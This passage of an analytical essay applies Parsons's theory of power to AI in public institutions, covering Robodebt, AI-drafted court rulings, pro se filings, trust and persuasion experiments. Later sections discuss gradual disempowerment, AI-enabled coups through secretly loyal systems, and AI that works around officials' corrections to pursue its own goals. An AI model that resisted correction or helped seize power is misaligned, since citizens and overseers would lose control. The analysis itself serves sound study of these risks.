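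The Pew question may also measure the wrong kind of trust. Republicans report more trust when a Republican is president, and Democrats when a Democrat is. A voter who thinks the present government does what is right only some of the time may still accept that he owes it taxes, like the voter on the losing side whom Parsons described. If so, Americans have lost confidence in the people who run the government without losing much of what Parsons meant by legitimation. That would defend his theory, but it would also mean that sixty years of falling trust, which commentators often treat as a sign of collapse, is not evidence of power deflation.

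The tax figures have limits too. The IRS estimates them from random audits, adds an allowance for income the auditors miss, and publishes the results years later. A rise in evasion of one or two percentage points would be hard to detect. The IRS's more recent figures are mostly projections that assume people still behave as they did in the audited years, so they cannot show whether behaviour has changed since.

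### Trust and infection

Taxes may be a poor test because a state can arrange to collect them from people who distrust it. During an epidemic, a state depends much more on what people do when no official is watching. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators published a study in *The Lancet* comparing 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021. They estimated how many people had been infected in each country, adjusted for factors such as national income and population density, and looked for what explained the remaining differences.

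Official scores of how well prepared each country was for a pandemic explained almost none of the differences in infections between countries. Countries where more people trusted the government had fewer infections, as did countries where more people trusted each other. Researchers calculated that the world would have had about 13% fewer infections if trust in government everywhere had been at least as high as in Denmark, and about 40% fewer if trust between people had been as high as in the top quarter of countries. Among middle- and high-income countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more of their people.

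The gap between the two figures is hard to explain with an account that centres on the authority of governments. It is easier to explain if part of what Parsons called collective power consists of people expecting their neighbours to act sensibly, whether or not anyone has ordered them to. Barnes's and Arendt's theories would both fit this explanation well.

These figures are estimates of what would have happened if the association between trust and infection were causal, which the study could not establish. Countries with high trust also tend to have less corruption, less inequality and better public services, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of these differences. The study did not directly measure whether people obeyed particular rules. It also compared countries with different levels of trust at the same time, rather than following changes in trust. It therefore cannot show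 that a country whose people lose trust in their government will lose control of the next epidemic, or that the loss of control would be sudden.

Even so, the extra infections are the clearest example in this evidence of a loss that was nobody else's gain. Someone who ignored a rule about gatherings got to spend an evening with friends, but if his neighbours ignored it too, he was more likely to fall ill. No rival government or group of citizens became better able to stop the virus.

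## How AI could inflate or deflate the authority of institutions

Institutions have begun to use AI to choose which tax returns to inspect, answer letters and draft rulings. The people who deal with them also use it to write complaints, appeals and lawsuits. An institution exercises *AI-mediated authority* when an AI system makes, drafts or enforces a binding decision for it. If Parsons was right about power, institutions could easily overextend this kind of authority.

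The researchers who have measured these changes studied courts, benefits offices and public opinion, and did not use Parsons's theory of power. Treating their numbers as signs of power inflation or deflation is an inference, and someone could accept every number and still reject that inference.

The inference rests on a simple condition. Suppose an institution issues N orders, people refuse or contest a share r of them, and the institution can hear and enforce C cases. It can back its orders as long as

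rN ≤ C.

The buildings department met this condition in its ordinary year, with 30 refusals and the capacity to handle 50. AI makes orders easier to issue, which raises N. It also makes objections easier to write and may make people less inclined to take an order on trust, both of which raise r. If C stays the same, a large enough rise in N inflates the institution's power, and a large enough rise in r deflates it. But AI may also help officials to hear and enforce cases. If C rises enough to keep up, the institution simply becomes more capable.

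### Debts that a computer worked out by division

The clearest precedent for a sudden rise in N involved no AI. In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. The tax office knew what each person had earned in a year, but the benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight. Officials had previously asked employers for the missing details, but under the scheme a computer estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the annual figure by 26.

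Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost his job and then honestly claimed benefits for six months. The program assumed he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which he earned nothing, and notified him that he owed money. He had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old. Before the scheme, the department made about 20,000 such checks a year. At the scheme's height, it started about 20,000 a week.

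The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It could not back these claims, because the law did not allow it to establish a debt by averaging alone. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, and members of the appeals tribunal later said the same in individual cases. The government kept sending letters and did not challenge those decisions in court, where a ruling would have bound it. In November 2019 it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato. It then refunded the money and settled a class action. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

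Before the scheme ended, about 381,000 people, or 88% of those affected, had paid something. The government took the money from some of them out of their tax refunds or later benefits, which Parsons would have called compulsion. But others seem to have paid because they assumed that someone had looked at their file before sending the letter. If so, the scheme relied on confidence built up by years of hand-checked letters, and it could go on doing so until enough people learned that nobody was checking.

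That fits the first half of power inflation, but Parsons also expected each claim to secure less as a result. Australians may have become slower to pay debts they really owed, but nobody seems to have measured this.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a little more AI. The Dutch tax administration paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications but could not see why the model had scored them so highly.

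The model only chose whom to investigate, but the harshest part of the scandal was a rule that officials applied themselves. If parents had missed a signature or failed to pay their small contribution, officials could accuse them of fraud and reclaim a whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Some parents lost their jobs or homes. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

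So the courts and bailiffs backed the Dutch demands, unlike the Australian ones. By the test of rN ≤ C, the Dutch tax administration was not inflating its power. It was using power that judges mistakenly treated as legitimate, which fits Lukes's worry about hidden domination better than Parsons's comparison with banking.

Inflation came afterwards, when the state promised more redress than its staff could deliver. A parliamentary committee condemned the treatment of the parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It promised each victim at least €30,000 and an individual assessment of any further losses. By 2025 the state had recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many had waited years for their assessments, which officials had to do by hand. But Dutch voters did not react as though the state had lost its authority. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party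 came first in the election two months after he resigned, and he returned to office.

### Two rulings that nobody had checked

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*, a law school intern working for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had done legal research with ChatGPT, and the resulting order quoted passages that did not exist. A clerk to Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help with drafting.

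The state's lawyers found that Wingate's order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted state law and mentioned four people unconnected to the case. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, he replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, removed the original from the public record and called the mistakes clerical. Both judges later admitted that their rulings had not gone through the usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

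Federal marshals and higher courts back a judge's orders, so either judge could probably have enforced the one he signed. He could not support its reasoning, however. AI had made it much quicker to write a plausible opinion, but someone still had to read the cases the opinion cited, and the staff did not.

Lawyers for the losing side then did the checking. They had a strong reason to look for mistakes and knew where to look, and they found the errors quickly. Most people who received a Robodebt letter had no lawyer, and that scheme lasted more than four years. The comparison suggests that unsupported orders last longest where the people who receive them are least able to check them. Two cases can't establish that, but it would be worth testing on the AI systems that now draft benefit and immigration decisions.

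There is no sign that anyone has begun to treat federal court orders as less binding. Two withdrawn rulings are very few in a system that, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, receives about 300,000 new civil lawsuits a year. Neals banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors thought that was the wrong lesson and argued that courts had more to gain by using AI.

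### When everyone files the claim they are entitled to

Parsons described power deflation as beginning with a loss of trust. But an institution that relies on credit can never meet every valid claim at once, so it might also run into trouble if claims became easier to make. A bank whose only branch is an hour's drive away can keep less cash than one whose customers withdraw money by phone, even if customers trust both banks equally.

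American federal courts provide the best counts. Anyone may sue there without a lawyer (*pro se*), but the rules are demanding and few people used to try. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, the economists Shah and Levy (2026) counted these cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. They also ran a sample of 1,600 complaints, some written by lawyers and some not, through software that detects AI-written text.

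| Year | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of all non-prisoner cases | Sampled complaints containing AI text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the rise | 23,210 a year (2005–22) | About 11% | 0.1% (2019–22) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

(The case counts are for fiscal years, which end in September, and the samples are for calendar years.) Almost all of the increase came from people who were suing rather than being sued. It was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit, foreclosure and similar cases, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened. The share hardly changed in patent or product liability cases. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

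Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused this rise, because everyone got access to the same chatbots at about the same time. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise, from 11.3% to 16.9%, and estimated that 13.9% of recent complaints not written on a standard form showed signs of AI drafting. Both studies rely on much the same court records, so their agreement on the rise is weaker confirmation than it looks.

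*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners' petitions as a comparison group for non-prisoner cases in the same 89 districts. Prisoners can seldom use a chatbot freely, so something that affected courts generally should have changed both groups. By 2025, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more in non-prisoner cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. The authors work for a company that produces AI benchmarks, but their court figures don't depend on its products.

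Their model also explains where new cases may come from. Suppose a woman has a claim worth $10,000. A lawyer would give her a 50% chance of winning but would cost $6,000, so hiring one would lose her $1,000 on average. On her own she has a 20% chance, worth $2,000, but writing the complaint would take effort that she values at $3,000, so she doesn't sue. If a chatbot reduces that effort to $1,000, filing becomes worthwhile. People who would otherwise have hired a lawyer may also switch to representing themselves, but Shah and Levy found that the number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall. Many of the new cases therefore probably come from people who would not otherwise have sued.

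One could call this an increase in power, in Parsons's sense, because the claim on the courts that Clara earns by paying her taxes is not worth much if she can't afford to make it. AI has made some of these claims usable. It also puts more of them in front of federal judges, whose number is set by Congress and has grown little since 1990. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions for a while in February 2023, when AI-written stories overwhelmed its editors, but a federal court can't close to new cases.

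So far the courts have coped. Shah and Levy found that about as many self-represented cases end within 180 days as before, but these cases now generate more activity. Every filing, order or hearing adds an entry to the case's docket, and by the spring of 2025 self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than the earlier average. Entries per self-represented case rose from 16.9 to 23.3, compared with a rise from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases where both sides had lawyers, who presumably use AI as well. Judges may have had time to spare, or they may now give each document less attention, and these data cannot show which.

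Few of the new plaintiffs win outright. Self-represented parties had clear wins in under 1% of the cases that ended within 180 days, both before and after the rise. Judges dismissed about 63% of these cases after the rise, compared with 60% before, and settlements went from about 20% to 23%. But the claim that a court must honour is the right to a hearing, so a judge has to read even a weak complaint before dismissing it, and the other side has to answer it. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, in which employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025.

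So these courts have not suffered power deflation, but r and N have both grown while C has barely moved. If delays come, a landlord or employer could defeat a good claim by contesting everything and waiting, even if everyone still trusted the judges. Shah and Levy expect federal agencies to have particular trouble, since plaintiffs' costs have fallen faster than the government's cost of replying. They think state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases and are easier to enter, have probably seen a larger rise, though they did not count it.

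### Trust in a government that uses AI

Lost trust could raise r in the way Parsons had in mind. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people respond when they learn that officials are handing work to AI. They recruited a sample that resembled the British population in age, sex and politics, and analysed the answers of 1,198 people. Each person read three short texts, about tax administration, welfare benefits and the assessment of defendants applying for bail.

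The researchers randomly varied the texts. Some described officials doing the work as they do now, and some described AI doing it and stressed the benefits. Others stressed the same benefits but added a paragraph about one risk, which was either that the state would come to depend on AI and lose its own skills, that people would find AI decisions hard to challenge, or that nobody could see how AI had reached them. After each text, people rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions, on scales from 1 to 7.

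Reading about the benefits of AI raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the feeling of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the text also named a risk, that feeling rose to about 5.4 and trust fell below the level for human officials. The share of people who answered on the "losing control" side of the scale was 45% for human officials and 82% for AI that the state depended on. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

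Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government that adopts AI gains trust at first because services improve, which encourages it to adopt more, until people notice what they can no longer check or undo. In Parsons's terms, early successes would attract deposits that the public might later withdraw all at once. Their experiment does not show such a withdrawal, since it measured each person's reaction to a text only once.

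The comparison is also unbalanced. The texts about AI could include a paragraph on what might go wrong, while the texts about officials did not mention that officials also lose files, act on prejudice and give no reasons. A reader who had just learned that the Dutch court supported the all-or-nothing rule for years might have reported less trust in people as well. The study also recorded feelings rather than obedience. Americans kept paying their taxes as they lost trust in Washington, so a loss of one or two points on a scale may not raise r.

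Of the warnings, the one that AI decisions would be hard to challenge most resembles Habermas's account of why people accept orders. In a smaller trial of the texts, it made people less likely to agree that they could effectively dispute an unfair decision by the state. If Habermas is right, a government could protect its authority by keeping appeals open, even when a machine makes the first decisions. But appeals use up C, and AI makes them easier to file.

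### True stories dismissed as fakes

AI can also weaken *influence*, in Parsons's sense of a capacity to be believed without proof. Once people know that software can fabricate a document or a video, someone incriminated by a real one can claim it is fake. The lawyers Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend".

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 American adults. Each person learned about an insensitive or embarrassing remark by a real politician who was no longer in office. The four politicians were two Democrats and two Republicans. Some people read a transcript, and in two of the experiments others watched the video. The politician's response, which the researchers had written, came next. In most of the experiments he either did not reply or falsely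 called the story misleading. Some of the false replies said that nobody can know what is true any more, and others blamed political opponents.

A false denial helped politicians when people had only read their words. In the two experiments that used both text and video, it raised support for these politicians by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by the field's standards. In the first of these, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Claiming the story was fake also worked better than apologizing. False denials usually did not help politicians whom people had watched on video, although blaming opponents did help in one of the two experiments.

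These results resemble a small deflation of influence. People stopped taking a written report on trust but still accepted video, much as nervous depositors stop accepting a bank's promise but still accept cash. The researchers finished collecting data in 2022, before it was easy to produce convincing video from a written description, so people may no longer accept video as readily. Someone would need to repeat the experiment to find out.

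Yet the false denials did not generally reduce trust in the media, as Schiff and colleagues had expected. Nor did they consistently make people doubt that the scandal had happened. Some people may have welcomed a reason to go on supporting someone from their own party. A politician can therefore benefit from doubt about one story without causing a general loss of trust in journalism, similar to a run on a bank. Single-exposure experiments cannot show whether thousands of such denials would cause one.

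### Whether cheap persuasion loses its value

The mayor could get her flood barrier only by persuading households that the charge for it was legitimate. If AI persuades people better than she can, she might use it to win their consent. Or persuasion might become so plentiful that it loses its value, as a currency does when a government prints too much.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters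 did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers held it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had "lied or made things up".

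This is not quite influence as Parsons described it. The engineer in his example persuades the budget officer through his reputation, while the people in these experiments did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. But like the budget officer, who couldn't check the engineer's sums, they couldn't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. They accepted much of what they read without proof, relying on a general habit of believing strangers who sound informed. An AI system can make such claims without limit, whether or not anything supports them, which looks like inflation of influence.

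If people noticed, they would presumably start to discount what they hear. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possibility and find little support for it so far, because studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. That evidence comes from people reading one message or holding a few conversations, so it doesn't show what would happen to someone whose mayor, landlord and political parties all sent an AI system to argue with her every week. Two equally good systems arguing for opposite policies might leave her views unchanged, and she might then stop listening to either. The mayor could then no longer persuade her by honest means, even about the river.

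A more definite limit is that the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the same policies again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. When people had a new chance to give money after four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

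A flood barrier that takes six years to build needs support that lasts longer than this. If a mayor relied on AI to win people's consent in the spring, much of it might be gone by the next budget, after she had already hired the engineers. Parsons would have called that reckless banking. She could have the AI persuade everyone again, but the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

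### Where AI adds capacity

The discussion so far relies on the assumption that AI leaves C roughly unchanged. Some governments have measured gains that suggest AI can increase C, which would let an institution safely make more commitments.

French swimming pools are a good example. A pool raises the property tax on a house, and many owners do not declare theirs. From late 2021 the French tax administration used software from Google and the consultancy Capgemini to look for pools in aerial photographs of nine *départements*. By August 2022 it had found more than 20,000 undeclared ones, worth about €10 million in tax. French newspapers had reported early in the trial that the software was wrong about 30% of the time and sometimes mistook solar panels for pools, but officials checked its findings before asking anyone to pay.

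The French tax office and the Australian benefits office were both matching data to find people who owed money. If the French had billed every owner their software flagged, as the Australians did, then at an error rate of 30% they would have sent out thousands of false demands, and owners would have had to prove that the software had mistaken something like a solar panel for a pool. Instead, the French used AI to decide where to look and left the binding decision to officials who could defend it. Other owners presumably learned that the tax office could now see their gardens. People evade less when they expect the authority to notice, so AI may have lowered r as well as raising C.

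Courts might gain in a similar way. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to estimate what would happen if judges followed a computer's predictions about which defendants would fail to return to court or commit crimes before trial. They estimated that the city could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed about 42% fewer people without more crime. These are simulations, and actual judges might have overruled the computer or used it badly. But they suggest that courts can prevent much more crime with the same number of jail cells if they choose better whom to detain.

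Evidence about office work is weaker, and officials who write letters faster do not necessarily decide more appeals. In 2025 the British government reported that 20,000 civil servants who tried Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. When the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial, it found no clear evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

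Hearing appeals is the hardest part of C to enlarge, because the person deciding has to weigh disputed evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test of AI systems on long legal tasks, in which the best system fully completed only about a quarter of them. Some checking is easier. A program that looks up every quotation in a draft could have caught the invented passages in the New Jersey ruling before anyone signed it. Shah and Levy suggest that courts might let judges use AI more freely or set up a new lower court to sort the simplest cases mostly with AI. If either reform worked, the courts could hear many more cases than they do now, but if it failed, they would be issuing unsupported rulings to people without lawyers, who are the least able to notice.

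Even a real gain in capacity changes what an institution depends on. Suppose Clara's city uses AI to assess property and hear first appeals, issues three times as many tax bills and lets most of its assessors retire. Its orders are well backed as long as the software works. If the supplier withdraws the software, or a court forbids its use, the bills remain but most of the people who could have defended them are gone. A bank that kept its reserves at another bank would be in a similar position, able to pay its depositors only as long as the other bank could pay it.

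## Whether anyone would gain the power that AI took from institutions

Suppose the company that supplies the tax software for Clara's city threatens to withdraw it. Most of the assessors have retired, so the mayor agrees to pay twice the old price. The company has gained leverage over the city, but it still can't send Clara a tax bill of its own or decide which streets to close. We would have to know who can do those things before we could say whether the company now has the power the city lost.

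### Four places the power could go

Suppose an AI system now picks the landlords for the buildings department, writes the repair orders and sends the contractors. The council then votes to put flats with small children first. An observer could count the repairs over the next year and check whether the vote changed the orders.

| Outcome | Repairs made | Who can change the orders | Who can stop them |
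| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power passes to a human group | As many as before, or more | A few people, such as the mayor's circle or the supplier | The same few people |
| Power passes to AI systems | As many as before, or more | The systems, which keep to their own choices after officials correct them | The systems |
| Everyone's power grows | More | The council, faster than before | Landlords and tenants, through appeals that officials hear in time |
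| Power is lost and no one holds it | Fewer | Nobody, because landlords ignore the orders | Any landlord who refuses |

Repairs could rise under three of these outcomes, so the performance figures that governments publish would not distinguish between them. A better test is whether the repair orders change after the council's vote. If they don't, officials need to find out whether the software is merely faulty because nobody has updated it, or is working around each correction in pursuit of its own goal. The department could also switch the system off for a week every year. If the staff can't issue orders without it, whoever controls the system has a veto over the city's repairs, even if they have never used it.

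One case doesn't fit the table. Landlords obey the orders and the council can't change the priorities, but nobody else has chosen those priorities either. The city can still get stairs mended, but no one can decide any longer whose stairs come first. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future of this kind, in which people keep their votes and formal authority while power moves to "optimization processes indifferent to human participation". It resembles what Arendt called rule by Nobody. Each time officials skip human judgement to save money, they lose some of the skill they would need to object later.

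Humanity as a whole may naturally lose power in this way, without anyone gaining it. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity has no defined seat of authority that a usurper could seize. Its control is a collective capacity to set and reset goals, which can shrink as people and institutions delegate one decision after another, often for good reasons.

### Institutions that stop needing people

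*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. Governments, economies and cultures mostly give people a fair amount of what they want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation, which gives those in charge a reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the votes, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

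A state needs people to pay taxes, work, fight and run its offices. One argument, which draws on Charles Tilly, is that the need for educated workers and willing soldiers pushed states towards public schools and wider political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse to shoot. AI could reduce each of these needs if governments taxed the profits of AI firms instead of wages, automated their surveillance and weapons, and let machines draft and interpret the law. Governments would have ordinary reasons to do this, because their rivals would be doing it, it would save money, and software that works as intended doesn't take bribes or build up a following.

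Taxes show how people could lose their leverage without any change in the law. Suppose Clara's city collects £45 million a year from its households and £5 million from a data centre. If a fifth of the households went on a tax strike, the city would lose £9 million, or 18% of its revenue, and the mayor would have to negotiate. Now suppose the data centre grows until it pays £405 million. The same strike would cost the city only 2% of its revenue. The residents would have the same rights as before, and the city may well spend more on them, but the mayor would no longer have to negotiate if they stopped paying.

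The economic part of the argument has the same form. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of total spending. If wages disappeared, people's purchases would determine much less of what firms produce. A government could tax the AI firms and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from one system to another. They think people might stay rich while losing influence (relative disempowerment), but in the worst case could become unable to meet their basic needs.

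Their best evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to answer less to their citizens. The evidence is mixed. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and concluded in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic, though Michael Ross and others dispute this for recent decades. Oil is also a weak test, because a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers still needs soldiers and clerks. If the argument is right, AI would remove several kinds of dependence at once, which has not happened in any country.

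### A bank that no longer needs its depositors

Gradual disempowerment resembles power deflation in that nobody has to seize power and each step makes the next more likely. A landlord who refuses makes refusal safer for the next landlord, and a firm or government that replaces its staff with AI makes it harder for its rivals to keep theirs. In both cases each participant may be acting sensibly.

But AI lets the institution stop depending on voluntary compliance, whereas in deflation people stop relying on the institution. Before AI, an institution could back its orders only while the number of refusals (rN) stayed within its enforcement capacity (C). Suppose the buildings department issues 2,000 orders and AI raises its enforcement capacity from 50 to 2,000. It can now enforce every order even if every landlord refuses. The department no longer needs credit from the public and can't suffer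 a run, just as a bank that keeps all its deposits in cash can always pay them out.

By Parsons's definition, the city's power has grown if residents still think it has a right to give these orders. If they don't, it has no power and only compels them, like the soldiers who collected £900 at gunpoint. The total amount of power, as he defines it, would then have fallen to zero, even though every staircase in the city gets mended. This counts as a loss of power that nobody gained only because the definition excludes what the city gained. Mann's terms work better. The city's infrastructural power has risen, and so has its despotic power, because it can now act without asking anyone.

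Parsons could have described what happens to Clara as closer to an inflation of power than to a deflation. In return for paying her tax she got a claim on the planning inspector and the courts, which the city honoured partly because it needed her to pay again next year. Once it no longer needs her tax, her claim may secure less and less. In 1991 Charles Calomiris and Charles Kahn argued that bank depositors' right to withdraw at any time gives bankers a reason to behave well. On this view the possibility of a run protects depositors, and citizens of a state that can't suffer power deflation have lost a similar protection.

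Automated enforcement also lets a city's government do more while leaving each resident less able to stop it. The reverse happened to the committee that began to require everyone's vote, which lost most of its capacity to act while each member gained a capacity to block. AI could have opposite effects on institutions in the same city. A court that hears cases without AI may get slower as filings pile up, which helps anyone who gains from delay, while a police department that uses AI needs fewer officers and so has fewer people who might refuse an order.

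People can usually recover from a deflation of power, because the landlords who stopped obeying could start again tomorrow. Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss that people can't reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence at a given time from permanent disempowerment, in which people's realistic means of regaining influence are gone for good. A city that relies on AI assessors but could retrain human ones within two years would not be permanently disempowered.

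The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would let things go so far. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he complains that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. As he reads it, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which is unlike most of history. He cites the bank panic to show that people respond to what they expect, so he thinks the largest disruptions may come from the expectation of advanced AI, before the technology arrives.

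His criticism is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why they think competition would defeat it. But the criticism suggests how power deflation could come first. People who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it while they can, just as depositors have a reason to withdraw their money when they hear that their bank will soon restrict withdrawals. Workers might strike before employers can replace them, and taxpayers might demand guarantees while the city still needs their money. Jedlička's forecast differs from the gloomier one mainly over whether they would act in time.

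### The people who might win

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author calls rough notes, accepts that most people might lose power this way but argues that some would gain it. If AI replaces human labour, the income goes to the people who own the machines. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could tax them heavily. Heads of government would keep their formal powers, and the leaders of AI companies would keep their companies. With honest AI advisers, they would learn of any threat to their position and could agree among themselves to stop it. The author guesses that, if engineers can make AI do what its owners want, everybody losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by AI that escapes control.

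This would count as a transfer of power to a human group, but an unusual one, because the winners could let the market take its course until nobody else had any leverage, without having to plan a coup.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied how people could deliberately use AI to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed many helpers, who could refuse, but AI could do their work. The report describes three ways this could put one person or a small group in control. A head of state or a company's leader could build an AI workforce that obeys only him. Someone could make AI systems secretly loyal to himself before others, including armies, use them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is very good at tasks such as hacking, strategy and weapons design.

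The number of helpers an order needs affects the chance that it is carried out. Suppose an unlawful order to clear a square needs 20 officers, each with an independent one in ten chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If two technicians with the same chance of refusing could clear the square with drones, the chance that both cooperate would be 0.9², or 81%. Real officers watch one another, as the Chinese officials did in 1967, so one refusal may set off many or none. But two technicians are much less likely to start a mutiny.

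The report and *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore both assume that rulers have had to treat people tolerably because they needed their help, but the two disagree about who benefits when that need ends. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued in a comment on LessWrong that the winners might not keep what they took, because a leader who used AI to seize a country would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it during the takeover. That would make it easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

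Competition is the other reason to doubt that the winners would be secure. Suppose two companies each control half of an economy worth 100, and each company's owners direct all of its half. A company that stops checking its AI systems grows faster, but the systems spend a fifth of what they manage on things that no owner wants. If one company stops checking, it grows to 70, of which its owners direct 56, and the other shrinks to 30. If both stop checking, each still has 50, but its owners direct only 40. So each company's owners get more by not checking, whatever the rival does (56 instead of 50, or 40 instead of 30), but when both stop checking, both groups of owners direct less than they did at the start.

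The missing 20 would be a loss to the owners as a group. The systems have gained it if they wanted whatever they spent it on, but nobody has if it went on the by-products of badly set targets. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* works through a similar possibility, with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms, which its author found more convincing than expected. The author still thinks that a few leaders who deal with each other repeatedly could agree to keep checking AI labour. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could check it at all once it becomes fast and complex enough, in which case an agreement would be hard to enforce. They also cite a warning from Beren Millidge, who observed that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. But the entrepreneurs were people,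 so this is a clearer example of power moving between people than of humanity losing it.

Before any of this happens, the likely winners are people who use AI well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone.

Some evidence already suggests that suppliers gain when a government relies on AI. In June and July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each, first to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, Google and xAI. A few weeks later the Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with the data company Palantir, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their assistants to federal agencies for a dollar, which makes sense if they expect agencies to find it hard to stop using them. Jedlička places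 these firms in what President Biden's farewell address of January 2025 called a "tech-industrial complex", which also includes banks, investors, universities and government agencies.

These contracts show that the government depends on the companies, but not that the companies can give it orders. A dispute in early 2026 tested whether they could. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing up to six months to phase them out, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In March a federal judge put the government's measures on hold while Anthropic's lawsuit continued.

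Anthropic had gained the ability to block certain uses of its own models, but not to act for the state, and the government could turn to a competitor the same day. The six months suggest that leaving a supplier was still difficult. If only one company had been able to do the work, its refusal would have settled what the military could do. So the number of suppliers and the time an agency needs to switch between them may be a better measure of power passing to AI companies than the size of their contracts.

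### Whether an AI system could hold power in Parsons's sense

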